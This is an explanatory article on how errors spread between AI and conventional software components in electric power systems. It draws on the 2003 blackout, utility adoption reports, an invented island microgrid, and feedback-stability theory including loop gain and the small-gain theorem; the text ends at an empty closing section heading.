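# Cascading failures between AI components in critical infrastructure

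## How AI components are combined in a power system

A power system consists of the plants that generate electricity, the lines and transformers that carry it, the customers who use it, and the equipment and people that keep supply and demand in balance. Software has done part of that balancing for decades. Older programs follow equations or rules that an engineer wrote, while machine learning models get their behaviour from fitting internal values to example data. One model may forecast demand, another may schedule generation, and a third may look for faults. An AI component is one such model, with a defined job and an output that another part of the system uses. A cascading failure between AI components begins with an error in one of them and spreads through the rest, because each acts on what the others produce or cause.

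Power grids are the natural case to study because communications, finance, transport and water supply all depend on electricity. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan et al., 2024) collects proposals to use machine learning for fault detection, state estimation, forecasting and several other grid tasks. But *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic et al., 2024) reports that few if any of the machine-learning tools proposed for contingency analysis, a central task, have reached utility control rooms.

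### From measurement to action

Generation has to match demand at every moment. When it falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal value (60 cycles per second in North America), and when it exceeds demand, the frequency rises. Large deviations can damage generators, and at very low frequencies automatic devices disconnect whole blocks of customers to protect the rest of the system. Operators also have little control over which lines the electricity flows through. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's 2004 report on the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance (roughly, their resistance to alternating current). A change at one power plant therefore alters the flow on distant lines.

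The chain from measurement to action starts with sensors at power plants and substations. They report whether each circuit breaker is open or closed, the voltage and the power flow. These readings usually reach the control room every few seconds, though some systems take minutes to complete a scan. According to *Real Time Grid Management*, a 2023 description of control-centre software, the readings come from slightly different moments, carry no time tags, arrive with varying delays and contain errors of unknown size.

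A state estimator combines measurements from the grid into one consistent picture. It uses a mathematical model of the network, including a list of the lines in service, and searches for the voltages and flows that best reconcile the model with the measurements. It typically runs every five minutes. If the list of lines is wrong, the measured flows contradict the model, and the program either returns a solution with a large mismatch or finds none. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which runs most of that state's grid, reported that both security analysis and dispatch use its estimator's output (ERCOT, 2006).

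Contingency analysis, the main form of security analysis, removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from the estimated state of the grid and recalculates the flows to find out whether that loss would overload something else. Operators receive a list of the harmful losses. Anderson and colleagues describe a North American rule that requires such an assessment every 30 minutes. Most utilities run one every five minutes, which leaves time to repair a model that fails to solve. A single run for the western grid may cover more than 9,000 possible losses.

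The estimator describes only the present, so scheduling also relies on forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output, given as expected megawatts for each coming interval. Forecast horizons differ a good deal even within one control room. Reuters Events' *Texas wind set for real-time forecast boost in move to faster dispatch* describes hourly wind forecasts for the next 168 hours and a then-planned forecast for the next two hours, updated every five minutes.

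In the organised US markets, the grid operator then schedules power plants twice. According to *Energy Markets*, by the federal energy regulator FERC, the operator chooses the cheapest set of plants for each hour of the next day, then revises that plan every few minutes during the day, a step called dispatch. *On the Viability of Stochastic Economic Dispatch* (Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) notes that US operators solve the dispatch problem every five minutes, mostly for a single period, and always in a deterministic form, which takes a single value for each input rather than a range. Even when a forecast for the next ten minutes is quite uncertain, that uncertainty is not passed on to the dispatch calculation.

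The dispatch program produces instructions for power plants. PJM, the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, sends each plant a signal every five minutes specifying how many megawatts to produce, and ERCOT's *Real Time 101* (2026) shows the same interval in Texas. Demand changes between signals, so a separate process corrects the mismatch between supply and demand. ERCOT's *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025) calls this process load frequency control, which adjusts generators' set points to hold the system at 60 cycles per second.

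Protection works much faster. Protective relays detect faults, which are short circuits or similar defects. A relay measures current and voltage at a line or machine and signals a breaker to open when the readings cross a preset threshold. It can act in less than a tenth of a second. Setting the threshold is a trade-off between tripping when nothing is wrong and missing real faults. High-impedance faults can produce readings that resemble normal operation, and Chen and colleagues describe them as a gap that researchers hope trained fault detectors will close. Opening a breaker changes the network, whichever device triggers it, and the sensors report the change on their next scan.

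The operators come last. Anderson and colleagues write that people in transmission control rooms still carry out most control actions, largely by talking to field crews and other control centres. Violations of the most serious limits could lead to instability or an uncontrolled blackout, so operators usually have to correct them within 15 minutes, cutting off customers if necessary.

### Four routes from one model to another

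The most visible way to combine components is direct input, where one program's output is another's data. In Texas, the dispatch program assumes that wind and solar output will stay constant, an assumption that fails every evening, when solar output falls. Mago explains in *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT* that since June 2021 a short-term solar forecast has corrected the total that dispatch aims for. When the forecast shows solar output about to fall, the target rises and other plants start moving early. In the first three weeks, the forecast's average error was 60 megawatts per five minutes, against 85 for a simple persistence method. Any remaining error passes straight into the dispatch instructions, which bind the plants immediately, according to ESIG, a group of grid specialists. All of this applies whether or not the forecast comes from machine learning.

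How much a direct input matters depends on how the receiving program uses it. One proposal that Chen and colleagues review uses neural networks to estimate the power entering or leaving the grid at various points, and feeds these estimates to the state estimator in place of missing measurements. The state estimator then treats the estimates as data, including any errors in them. Another proposal uses a small neural network only to supply a starting guess for a conventional solver. Errors matter less in that arrangement because the solver still checks its answer against the measurements, although a bad enough guess could keep it from reaching a good answer.

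Errors also spread through the physical grid, without any data link between components. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, a heavily loaded line in Ohio, Sammis-Star, carried so much current at such a low voltage that its relay could not distinguish the overload from a distant short circuit. The relay opened the line, as designed. The power moved to other lines, whose relays got similar readings and opened them too, without any messages between relays. Trained models could interact in the same way, even if a diagram of the software showed no connection between them. For example, a scheduler could shift a large block of demand and make the current on a feeder jump, and a fault detector that wasn't trained on such jumps could classify it as a fault.

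One component can also affect another more slowly, through later training data. Suppose a scheduler holds back demand on hot afternoons. The meters record low consumption, and when engineers retrain the demand forecaster on those records, it learns that hot afternoons bring low consumption, even though customers wanted more power than they got. The forecaster's error may appear months after the scheduler's action, when few people would think to connect them. Training data can also mislead without any such interaction. Anderson and colleagues regard the constantly changing layout of the transmission grid as a fundamental obstacle to valid training data for contingency tools.

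The remaining route is through an operator who believes a wrong output and acts on it. According to Anderson and colleagues, an experienced operator recognises a pattern in the displays, thinks of a single remedy, and checks it by mental rehearsal and by simulation. This is a safeguard, but the display and the simulation may rest on the same state estimate, in which case the check confirms the mistake. Operators can also stop an error that any program would have passed along. They use rules of thumb, such as checking that the power flowing into a junction equals the power flowing out, and they tend to be sceptical of new tools. Whether an operator blocks or amplifies an error depends largely on whether they can get independent information.

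### The vocabulary of spreading failure

In a cascade, one failure or error makes others more likely, so the harm spreads beyond its starting point. For example, a wind forecast that is too high can leave too few plants running, which forces a hurried dispatch that overloads a line.

In a feedback loop, a component's output becomes part of its own later input, either directly or through the physical system. For example, a scheduler postpones vehicle charging because of a demand forecast, which changes the readings used to make the next forecast. Whether an error shrinks or grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which each pass through the loop multiplies it.

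In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the next, with little slack or time to intervene. For example, when one of two parallel power lines trips, its share of the power moves to the other before anyone in the control room can react.

A common-cause failure disables several components at once because they share a weakness, such as reliance on the same sensor, data or design. For example, one lightning strike can disable two power lines that hang from the same towers. This differs from a cascade, in which one component's failure causes another's, but a common-cause failure can start a cascade.

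A model is opaque when people cannot tell from its structure or output why it produced a result. For example, when a neural network forecasts an oddly low evening peak in demand, the operator has no way to find out whether the weather, the calendar or a broken meter is responsible. Opacity is partly due to size. The deep networks that Chen and colleagues describe typically have dozens of layers and millions or billions of adjustable values.

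### Wrong decisions and overloaded lines

The word "cascade" has an older and narrower meaning in power engineering. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force uses it for the sequential tripping of many lines and generators over a widening area, and says that people cannot stop the process once it has started. In a small example from Anderson and colleagues, two parallel lines each carry about 70 per cent of their limit while a third is out of service. If one of the two trips, the load on the other rises to 140 per cent of its limit by simple addition, or about 135 per cent in a full simulation. Either load is enough to trip the second line, and the power it carried must then flow elsewhere.

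A cascade of wrong decisions spreads through forecasts, estimates, schedules and people's beliefs. It can last for hours, and every line may stay in service. This kind of cascade and a physical one can occur separately, but wrong decisions can also start a physical cascade, most clearly by increasing the load on lines. If a demand forecast is too low, too little local generation is scheduled, the area imports the difference, and the lines that bring in the power run closer to their limits.

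A shortage of local generation can have a large effect. At 13:31 on the day of the 2003 blackout, a 597-megawatt generating unit near Cleveland tripped offline. Investigators later simulated the grid as it stood after the area's first important line failure, at 15:05, and found that some further losses would have pushed lines beyond their emergency ratings. With the unit running in the simulation, those overloads disappeared. A forecast didn't cause the shutdown, but a schedule that wrongly left the unit off would have removed the same power from the same place.

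Bad information can also contribute to a physical cascade by preventing a remedy. The state estimator at MISO, the Midwest's regional coordinator, was effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04 that day. At first its model lacked the correct status of one line. An analyst fixed that but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. By the time somebody noticed, a second line had tripped in southern Ohio, and the model still listed it as in service. The outage of this second line had no significant electrical effect on the area where the blackout began. The investigators judged that it mattered only because it kept the estimator from working, and so kept MISO from issuing warnings.

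Meanwhile, the alarm software at the local utility, FirstEnergy, had failed shortly after 14:14 without its operators knowing. They trusted their outdated displays and discounted phone calls about growing trouble. From 15:05 the utility's lines began to fail, mostly because they sagged into overgrown trees. The only step that might still have averted the blackout was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron by about 15:46, and nobody took it. The Sammis-Star line tripped just before 16:06. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had gone offline.

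This was conventional software, so the case is not evidence of how trained models fail. It does show how the two cascades were connected and the limits of that connection. The software failures did not cause the lines to touch the trees, but they left people without hours they could have used to prepare for the next loss. Software failures also took out FirstEnergy's automatic generation control for two short periods that afternoon, apparently with no effect on the blackout.

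Two related subjects are easy to confuse with failures between AI components. The first is the use of machine learning to predict physical cascades, for instance to estimate which lines would trip after a given fault. This concerns the accuracy of a single model, and involves interaction only when another component or an operator acts on the prediction. The second is the electricity that data centres consume. A data centre full of AI hardware can strain a grid, but it does so as a consumer of electricity, as a smelter would.

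### An invented island microgrid

A hypothetical island microgrid illustrates these connections. Its demand peaks at 10 megawatts, and it has no cable to the mainland, so no neighbouring system can cover a shortfall. Part of the demand is flexible, because water pumps, cold stores and vehicle chargers can run somewhat earlier or later without much inconvenience. One set of sensors measures voltages and currents across the island, and three kinds of AI component use the readings.

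| Part | What it reads | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecaster | Recent demand from the shared sensors, weather, time of day | Expected demand, to the scheduler and the operator |
| Scheduler | The forecast and the state of the generators | Set points to generators; instructions to flexible load |
| Fault detectors | Voltages and currents from the shared sensors | Orders to open breakers; alarms to the operator |
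| Operator | The forecast, the schedule and the alarms | Corrections to any of the above |

The scheduler uses the forecast as a direct input. If the forecast is too high for the early evening, the scheduler delays the pumps and chargers. Actual demand then falls, as do the currents on the island's feeders. The forecaster and the fault detectors both receive this change through the sensors, although the scheduler has sent nothing to either. When the pumps and chargers restart together, the currents jump, and the fault detectors must distinguish the jump from a real fault. If a detector mistakes it for a fault and opens a breaker, a district loses power. Metered demand drops again, and the forecaster's data does not show whether the drop came from an outage or from customers switching things off.

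The island's engineers retrain the forecaster every few months on a log of all these readings. The log records the demand that the scheduler allowed and the breakers left connected, which is not always what customers would have used. The operator may notice an unusual evening and override the schedule, but the control room screens rely on the same sensors. A current sensor that drifts low would therefore distort the forecast, the fault detectors' readings and the operator's view of both at the same time, without any of them passing an error to another.

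## What surveys and official studies say about AI in control rooms

The invented island has more layers of AI than any real control room described in detail in surveys and official studies from 2024 to 2026. In the documented cases, trained models mostly make forecasts, check data for errors or summarise records, and a person decides what to do with the result. The closest case is the California grid operator's system for reviewing maintenance outages, in which several AI programs share information before a person sees their work. But most of the studies list uses of AI without tracing where each output goes, so the lack of a documented chain is only weak evidence that none exists.

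### How far adoption has gone

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries between late 2022 and early 2023. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a technical brochure that a CIGRE working group finished in mid-2024, draws on the results. Only 58 participants were system operators, the organisations that run transmission or distribution networks. The survey covered AI uses under consideration as well as those in service, so it is a better guide to interest than to deployment. It also closed within months of ChatGPT's release and can hardly reflect the later interest in language models.

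The working group then chose five uses, judging them by maturity and by the industry's interest:

- forecasting of wind and solar output
- dynamic security assessment, which estimates whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance
- congestion management, which looks for ways to relieve overloaded lines
- an assistant that manages and reports alarms
- visual inspection of equipment

According to CIGRE, all five tools are, or could be, part of a single operator's workflow from end to end. For cascades, that matters more than the number of tools. If a control room had all five and the wind forecast was too low, the expected flow on a line out of the windy area would also be too low. The security assessment could then approve an unsafe state, and the congestion tool would find nothing to relieve. The qualifier "could be" is important, though, because it includes arrangements that nobody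 has yet built.

American evidence from the same period points to slow adoption. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM described its own work as experimentation and did not expect the technology to reach its full potential quickly. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered a wider range of industries. It reviewed federal agencies' reports on energy, water and finance, and some academic and industry literature, with particular attention to operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. It found no explicit example of generative AI, which produces text or other content, in operational technology. Older kinds of machine learning had a limited role there,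 partly because operators feared causing errors in critical equipment.

Many of the applications in that literature existed only in laboratories or other controlled settings. The designers of one irrigation controller, for example, used data from real fields but never tested the controller in one. The official reports left out basic facts. The US Department of Energy's report discussed both "AI-directed" and "AI-assisted" control of energy infrastructure, but did not specify whether these terms referred to generative models or older ones. The Department of Homeland Security sorted more than 150 uses of AI into ten categories but did not list the individual uses. Crichton and colleagues concluded that nobody knows how many of the thousands of organisations in finance, energy and water use AI, or for what.

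### Who acts on the output

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools that the Texas grid operator uses. One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, individually and in total, and the other predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and look two hours, a day and a week ahead. Staff read the forecasts in an internal web tool, where they investigate market problems, and ERCOT describes no direct connection between the forecasts and the dispatch program. The short-term solar forecast affects dispatch more directly, because ERCOT has used it to correct its dispatch target since 2021, but the program that receives it is a conventional optimiser.

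The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has gone further in combining models. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes CAISO's system for reviewing outage requests, which owners of power plants and lines submit before taking equipment out of service. The article's figures come from a supplier and its customer, because Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, which built the software with CAISO, and the article summarises a panel that OATI convened at an engineering conference.

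CAISO receives more than 500 new outage requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment each day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Khuhro estimates that analysts spend roughly 40 hours reviewing each day of outages, which works out to about three and a half minutes for each of the 700 new requests. The software now analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes every night, before the reviewers start work.

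Several agents, programs that use generative AI to carry out tasks towards a goal, divide the job. One writes the nightly report and flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures and past outages, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. An event or a coordinating program, the orchestrator, triggers further agents that combine these functions. These agents analyse, monitor and advise, although Khuhro calls them autonomous. Human reviewers see the evidence for each recommendation and make the final decision.

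This account gives times saved but no rate of missed problems or false alarms, so it is hard to judge how much protection the reviewers provide. When an audience member asked how to test for critical events that a model misses, the panel recommended comparing the model's outputs with those of classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence weakens if reviewers come to rely on the nightly report and stop examining requests themselves. The CIGRE group similarly cited the World Economic Forum's concern about over-reliance on technology in financial markets, and warned that reduced oversight can leave people understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect operations.

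New York's utilities appear to use AI further from real-time control. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a 2026 collection of news reports, Consolidated Edison applies AI to customer service, inspections, mapping and the early detection of equipment problems. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation near its equipment. An error in detecting equipment problems or analysing vegetation could leave a fault or an overgrown tree in place for weeks, but it would not change a generator's output within minutes.

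| Use | Stage | Who acts on the output | Connection to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery and large-customer forecasts (ERCOT) | In use | Staff who investigate market problems | Several models averaged; no direct link to dispatch described |
| Detection of price anomalies (ERCOT) | In development in 2025 | Market validation team | Examines the data that enters dispatch |
| Outage review (Khuhro) | In use | Human reviewers | Agents share context through an orchestrator |
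| Equipment and vegetation inspection (Utility Dive) | In use | Not reported | None reported |
| Five uses in one workflow (CIGRE) | In use or possible | Mainly operators | Possible, but extent unclear |

### Where the outputs meet

The Texas forecasts combine several models without feeding one model's output into another. ERCOT runs seven kinds of model, most of them based on decision trees, and averages their results. If only one model overestimates the batteries' charge, averaging reduces the error. But if faulty meter data makes every model's estimate 300 megawatt-hours too high, the average is 300 megawatt-hours too high as well. The danger is therefore a common-cause failure. For some extreme weather, a separate neural network provides an additional forecast, and staff may find that it disagrees with the average.

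ERCOT also provides rare evidence of how long bad data can circulate. Its market validation team looks for anomalies in real-time prices, such as sudden spikes, and found that most of them came from wrong input data for the dispatch program. The team finds them with fixed rules, a slow and error-prone process, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. A program that runs every five minutes runs about 52,000 times in six months, so a persistent input error has many chances to do harm even if it doesn't affect every run.

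This is evidence about conventional software, and ERCOT does not attribute the errors to machine learning. A new tool for finding such errors combines statistical tests with machine learning to examine both prices and the data that enters dispatch. Early results suggest that it finds causes faster, though ERCOT gives no figures for the errors it misses. If the past records used to train such a tool contain errors that nobody noticed, the model may learn to treat them as normal.

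Some of the uses ERCOT is considering would connect programs more closely. One would use a trained model to correct the results of an existing calculation of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Another would predict how customers respond to electricity prices, which the market's dispatch calculation sets partly from expected demand. Feeding that prediction into dispatch would create a feedback loop, because the predicted response to prices would help set those prices. ERCOT has not announced such a connection, and it describes its whole list as preliminary.

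ERCOT reports that much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent, scattered across systems and hard to reach. It wants to make fixing this a top priority because poor data leads to misleading predictions. Models trained on the same flawed data could share its gaps, even if different teams built them for different jobs. ERCOT also expects to have to keep retuning its models as the grid changes. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of interpreting and explaining the models' results.

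In California the agents share context directly, so one agent can pass its mistakes to another. For example, if the agent that writes the nightly report lists a line as available when it is due for repair, and a second agent uses that report to answer a question, the reviewer would see the same mistake twice, apparently from two sources. Citations would help if they led back to the original outage record. Khuhro does not report such a failure or explain how the software would distinguish independent confirmation from repetition.

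The consequences could also reach programs outside the review. Khuhro writes that an outage request must be complete, with its modelling checked, by the time it reaches real-time operations. A mistake still there at that point could put the wrong lines into the network model, and in 2003 one line with the wrong status stopped a state estimator from working. A reviewer still has to approve the agents' work before it can affect the grid, so this is a possible path for an error and not a known incident.

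At the same panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory presented a design in which agents coordinate and call conventional programs to calculate power flows. An agent would look for overloads and voltage problems, propose an action, and then repeat the contingency analysis with that action in place. According to Khuhro, Anderson warned that old or poorly managed data leads to false answers and potentially to cascading failures. This was an engineer's warning about a design and included no measured failure rate. The panel also advised against continuously retraining models on the live state of the grid, which it distinguished from using operators' feedback to guide later improvements. Avoiding such retraining removes the fastest way for one model's actions to enter another's training data.

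### The failures that officials and experts expected

In October 2023 a presidential order required US agencies to assess how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable to failures and attacks. CSET held a workshop in June 2024 for federal officials, researchers, companies and representatives of five infrastructure sectors. Microsoft paid for the workshop and the report on it, and Crichton and colleagues state that the views are their own. The report records informed concern in 2024 and has no official standing.

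Much of the discussion concerned attacks, but participants also expected trouble from AI systems that operators install themselves. Adding AI makes infrastructure more complex. Some models are opaque, and nobody can test every input a newer model might receive. Few people understand both AI and infrastructure well enough to make up for this. Once a model controls physical equipment, thorough testing may be prohibitively expensive or technically impossible. Energy, water and communications providers also have few opportunities to take their systems offline.

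All of these difficulties grow when models depend on one another. Testing one model under ten operating conditions takes ten runs, but three connected models that can each be in any of ten conditions have a thousand combinations. Approving each model separately would therefore leave most of these combinations untested. Crichton and colleagues raise a general concern about complexity but do not make this calculation.

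They also describe a conflict between AI and the way infrastructure companies handle rules. A typical requirement is one that equipment either meets or fails. A trained model has only some probability of producing the right result, so its owner has to decide how much error to accept. Workshop participants reported confusion over who should make that decision. Companies often split the responsibility among several executives or give it to an existing one, usually the chief data officer. Responsibility would be even harder to assign for an error that passed between two departments' models.

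US infrastructure companies have established channels for reporting cyber incidents, but Crichton and colleagues found no clear channel for AI failures that involve no attack. Participants saw the value of sharing such cases but disagreed about whether reporting should be formal or voluntary. A forecasting error that disrupted a schedule and then caused errors in a fault detector might therefore be recorded as three unrelated faults, or not at all, so the absence of reported cascades is weak evidence that they are rare.

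On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list all their uses of AI. It said that problems such as hallucinations (plausible but false outputs), configuration errors and "functional brittleness" could harm the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. As Utility Dive reports them, these are weaknesses of individual systems, though unusual output from one model could also disrupt another that is brittle.

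### Connections missing from the counts

The New York inquiry, which Utility Dive calls an audit, has only begun. The utilities have 60 days to reply, until mid-November 2026. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The reported requirements do not include a map of which systems exchange data. A utility with five AI systems could have up to twenty one-way links between them, and its list of uses would not have to show any of them.

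Besides the links between programs, a regulator judging the risk of a cascade would need to know which sensors and data each model relies on, who or what receives its output, and how long a person has to stop a wrong action. The regulator would also need training records. The accounts from Texas and California provide some of this information, but operators and suppliers chose which projects to describe and had reasons to choose successful ones.

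Even a complete map would not show how well human approval works as a safeguard. In California, the reviewers can reject any recommendation, but Khuhro gives no figure for how often they do.

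## Theory of feedback between models

A complete map of the links between models would show where an error can travel, but not whether it grows on the way. Control theory (the mathematics of systems that respond to their own effects) shows that an error in a closed path dies away if the loop gain is below one and grows if it is above one. The calculation is short, but finding the gain of a trained model is much harder.

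### Loop gain on the island

On the invented island, the loop starts when the demand forecast is too high. In response, the scheduler postpones some pumps and chargers. The postponed load arrives one cycle later, the meters record it, and the forecaster counts part of it as growth in customer demand. The next forecast is therefore also too high.

The loop gain is the product of three ratios. The scheduler instructs 0.8 megawatts of load shift for each megawatt of forecast error. The devices shift 1.25 megawatts for each megawatt instructed, because they switch in whole units and overshoot. The forecaster carries 0.6 of the shift it observes into its next forecast. The gain is therefore 0.8 × 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.6, and a single error of 0.2 megawatts shrinks to 0.12 megawatts after one cycle, 0.072 after two, and about 0.001 after ten.

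Real forecasters make new errors all the time, though. Suppose a new error of 0.2 megawatts, always in the same direction, enters every cycle. The total error goes from 0.2 to 0.32, then 0.39, then 0.44, and settles where the loop removes as much as the forecaster adds. At that point the error e satisfies e = 0.6e + 0.2, so e is 0.5 megawatts, two and a half times the forecaster's own error, even though the loop is stable. In general, a loop with gain g multiplies a steady error by 1/(1 − g), which is 5 at a gain of 0.8 and 20 at 0.95, so the error can make a loop useless well before the loop becomes unstable.

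Now the engineers install a new forecaster that follows recent readings more closely, and the 0.6 becomes 1.1. The scheduler and the devices don't change, but the loop gain rises to 0.8 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.1. A single 0.2-megawatt error grows to about 0.52 megawatts after ten cycles. If a new error of that initial size enters every cycle, ten such errors add up to about 3.2 megawatts, almost a third of the island's peak demand. Engineers use the term "entanglement" for this kind of dependence, in which changing one model alters how well the others work.

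A test on past data could easily miss the problem, because the records contain the load shifts that the old forecasts caused and don't change when the new forecaster produces different numbers. The new forecaster may even score better than the old one, since following recent readings closely is often a good way to forecast.

### Opposite signs and late readings

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) distinguishes self-fulfilling loops, in which a prediction makes similar cases more likely, from self-defeating ones, in which it makes them less likely. The island's loop is self-fulfilling, because a high forecast creates load that keeps the next forecast high. A different forecaster might respond mainly to the drop in demand when the scheduler postpones load. Then a forecast that is too high leads to one that is too low, the scheduler brings load forward, and the next forecast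 is too high again. The gain is negative, so the error changes sign on every trip around the loop.

| Cycles after a single 0.2 MW error | Gain 0.6 | Gain 1.1 | Gain −0.6 | Gain −1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.220 | −0.120 | −0.220 |
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.242 | 0.072 | 0.242 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.322 | −0.016 | −0.322 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.519 | 0.001 | 0.519 |

Whether a single error dies out depends only on the size of the gain. The sign matters more when the error persists. If the gain is −0.6 and the forecaster adds a new error of 0.2 megawatts every cycle, the total error settles at 0.2/1.6, or 0.125 megawatts, which is less than the forecaster's own error. Engineers build negative feedback into controllers for this reason, including those that hold a grid's frequency steady.

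Delay can make a stable feedback loop unstable. Suppose a controller corrects an imbalance between supply and demand by shifting 1.2 megawatts for every megawatt of imbalance in its readings. With current readings, an imbalance of 0.2 megawatts becomes −0.04 and then 0.008. With readings one cycle old, the controller keeps correcting an imbalance that has already gone, and the imbalance swings ever wider, to −0.28, 0.38 and then −0.51. To prevent this, the correction must stay below 1 megawatt per megawatt of imbalance with a one-cycle delay, and below about 0.62 with a two-cycle delay. Controllers therefore need to make smaller corrections when their data is older, which matters on grids whose sensor scans take minutes.

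### The small-gain theorem

Multiplying three constants works only if each component responds in proportion to its input, and trained models rarely do. In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, Zames (1966) looked for conditions under which a feedback system stays bounded, without assuming that its parts are linear or unchanging over time. His conditions concern the open loop, so an engineer can check them before connecting the components.

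The result, now known as the small-gain theorem, defines a component's gain cautiously, as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all possible inputs, where size covers the whole signal over time. If two components are each stable alone and the product of their gains, G₁ × G₂, is less than one, the loop connecting them is also stable, meaning that a disturbance of limited size produces signals of limited size everywhere in the loop.

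The proof idea is short. Let E₁ and E₂ be the sizes of the signals entering the two components, and U₁ and U₂ the sizes of the outside disturbances. Each component receives its own disturbance plus the other's output, so E₁ is at most U₁ + G₂E₂, and E₂ is at most U₂ + G₁E₁. Substituting the second into the first gives

E₁ ≤ (U₁ + G₂U₂) / (1 − G₁G₂).

This bound is valid only if the denominator is positive. On the island, the scheduler and devices together have a gain of 1.0, and the forecaster has a gain of 0.6. A disturbance of 0.2 megawatts in the forecast therefore produces an error of at most 0.5, which matches the earlier cycle-by-cycle calculation.

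The theorem is attractive for opaque models because applying it doesn't require knowing why a model produces an output. The engineer does need to know every component in the loop, including the pumps, the chargers and the customers who use them, and needs a bound on each component's gain that holds for every input it could meet. Testing alone cannot establish this bound. If the largest amplification in a thousand trials was 0.7, the true gain is at least 0.7, but an untried input might produce 2.

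A product of gains above one does not show that the loop is unstable, because the small-gain theorem ignores timing and sign. Griggs, Anderson and colleagues (2007) count this theorem and the passivity theorem among the most important results on feedback stability. Roughly, a passive component cannot give out more energy than it has taken in. Many physical devices have this property, which can keep a loop stable even when the gains are large, but the way engineers train a demand forecaster does not give it an equivalent property.

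### Electricity prices as a feedback path

Prices can also create a feedback loop. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market in which households pay the wholesale price and adjust their use to it. The grid operator knows what the power plants charge but not how much customers value electricity, so it has to forecast demand. In the simplest version, it expects demand in the next interval to equal demand in the last one, which is called a persistence forecast. It then sets the price at the cost of the last megawatt needed to meet the forecast. Customers respond to that price, and the resulting demand becomes the next forecast.

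The loop gain here depends on two elasticities, the percentage changes in demand and in supply that follow a 1 per cent change in price. Suppose the demand elasticity is 0.4 and the supply elasticity is 0.5. A price 1 per cent above its resting point lowers demand by 0.4 per cent, and the operator lowers its forecast by the same amount. To cut the plants' output by 0.4 per cent, the next price must be 0.8 per cent below the resting point. The gain is therefore −0.4/0.5, or −0.8, and the price swings around its resting point in shrinking steps. With a demand elasticity of 0.6, the gain would be −1.2 and the swings would grow.

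Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity stays below one at every price. They also bounded the volatility of a stable market under continual small disturbances. The bound is a constant divided by one minus the largest value of this ratio, so it rises steeply as that value nears one.

One of their examples can be worked by hand. Producing x units costs x², so the last unit costs 2x. At price p, customers buy a fixed amount u plus a flexible amount 1/(4p²). The next price is the cost of the last unit needed to meet that demand, 2u + 1/(2p²). With no fixed demand and a starting price of 0.80, near the equilibrium of 0.79, the price swings more and more widely, through 0.78, 0.82, 0.75, 0.90, 0.62 and 1.32. With u at 0.5 and a starting price of 1.00, it moves through 1.50, 1.22, 1.33 and 1.28 and converges on 1.30. Fixed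 demand stabilizes the price because a smaller share of total demand then responds to price.

The same example shows how cautious a worst-case test can be. With u at 0.5, the largest elasticity ratio is 2, because at very low prices the flexible part is much larger than the fixed part. The simple test therefore doesn't guarantee stability, but the market is stable, with a gain of only about −0.46 near the resting point. Roozbehani and colleagues recovered a guarantee by generalising the definition of elasticity, which brought the largest ratio down to 0.46. But choosing the right definition required knowing the supply and demand curves, and a real operator doesn't have the demand curve.

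They also simulated full days with a new price every five minutes and average demand of about 4 gigawatts. In one market, where little of the usual fixed demand remained, prices were 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing, and the system was unstable for practical purposes. In another, which kept 70 per cent of the fixed demand and had a different cost curve, demand was 2.3 times as volatile.

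Roozbehani and colleagues tried linear forecasts that combine several past demand readings instead of copying the last one. Once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, these could not stabilize an unstable market from every starting point, although they could calm small disturbances at ratios up to roughly 3. A forecaster that also used information about how customers respond to price could look for a price at which forecast and demand agree. This is the argument for the customer-response model that ERCOT is considering, but Roozbehani and colleagues left the value of such information as an open question, and errors in the model could also distort the demand data used to check it.

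The model leaves out congested transmission lines and limits on generator capacity, and it assumes ample reserves. Adding realistic limits would not always make it more stable. A limit on how fast customers can change their electricity use has a stabilising effect, but in earlier work by Cho and Meyn, which Roozbehani and colleagues discuss, the limit on how fast power plants can change output was the source of volatility. The model also contains no machine learning. It is relevant to trained models because batteries and appliances under automatic control tend to make demand more responsive to price, which raises the loop gain however well each device performs its own task.

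### The slower loop through retraining

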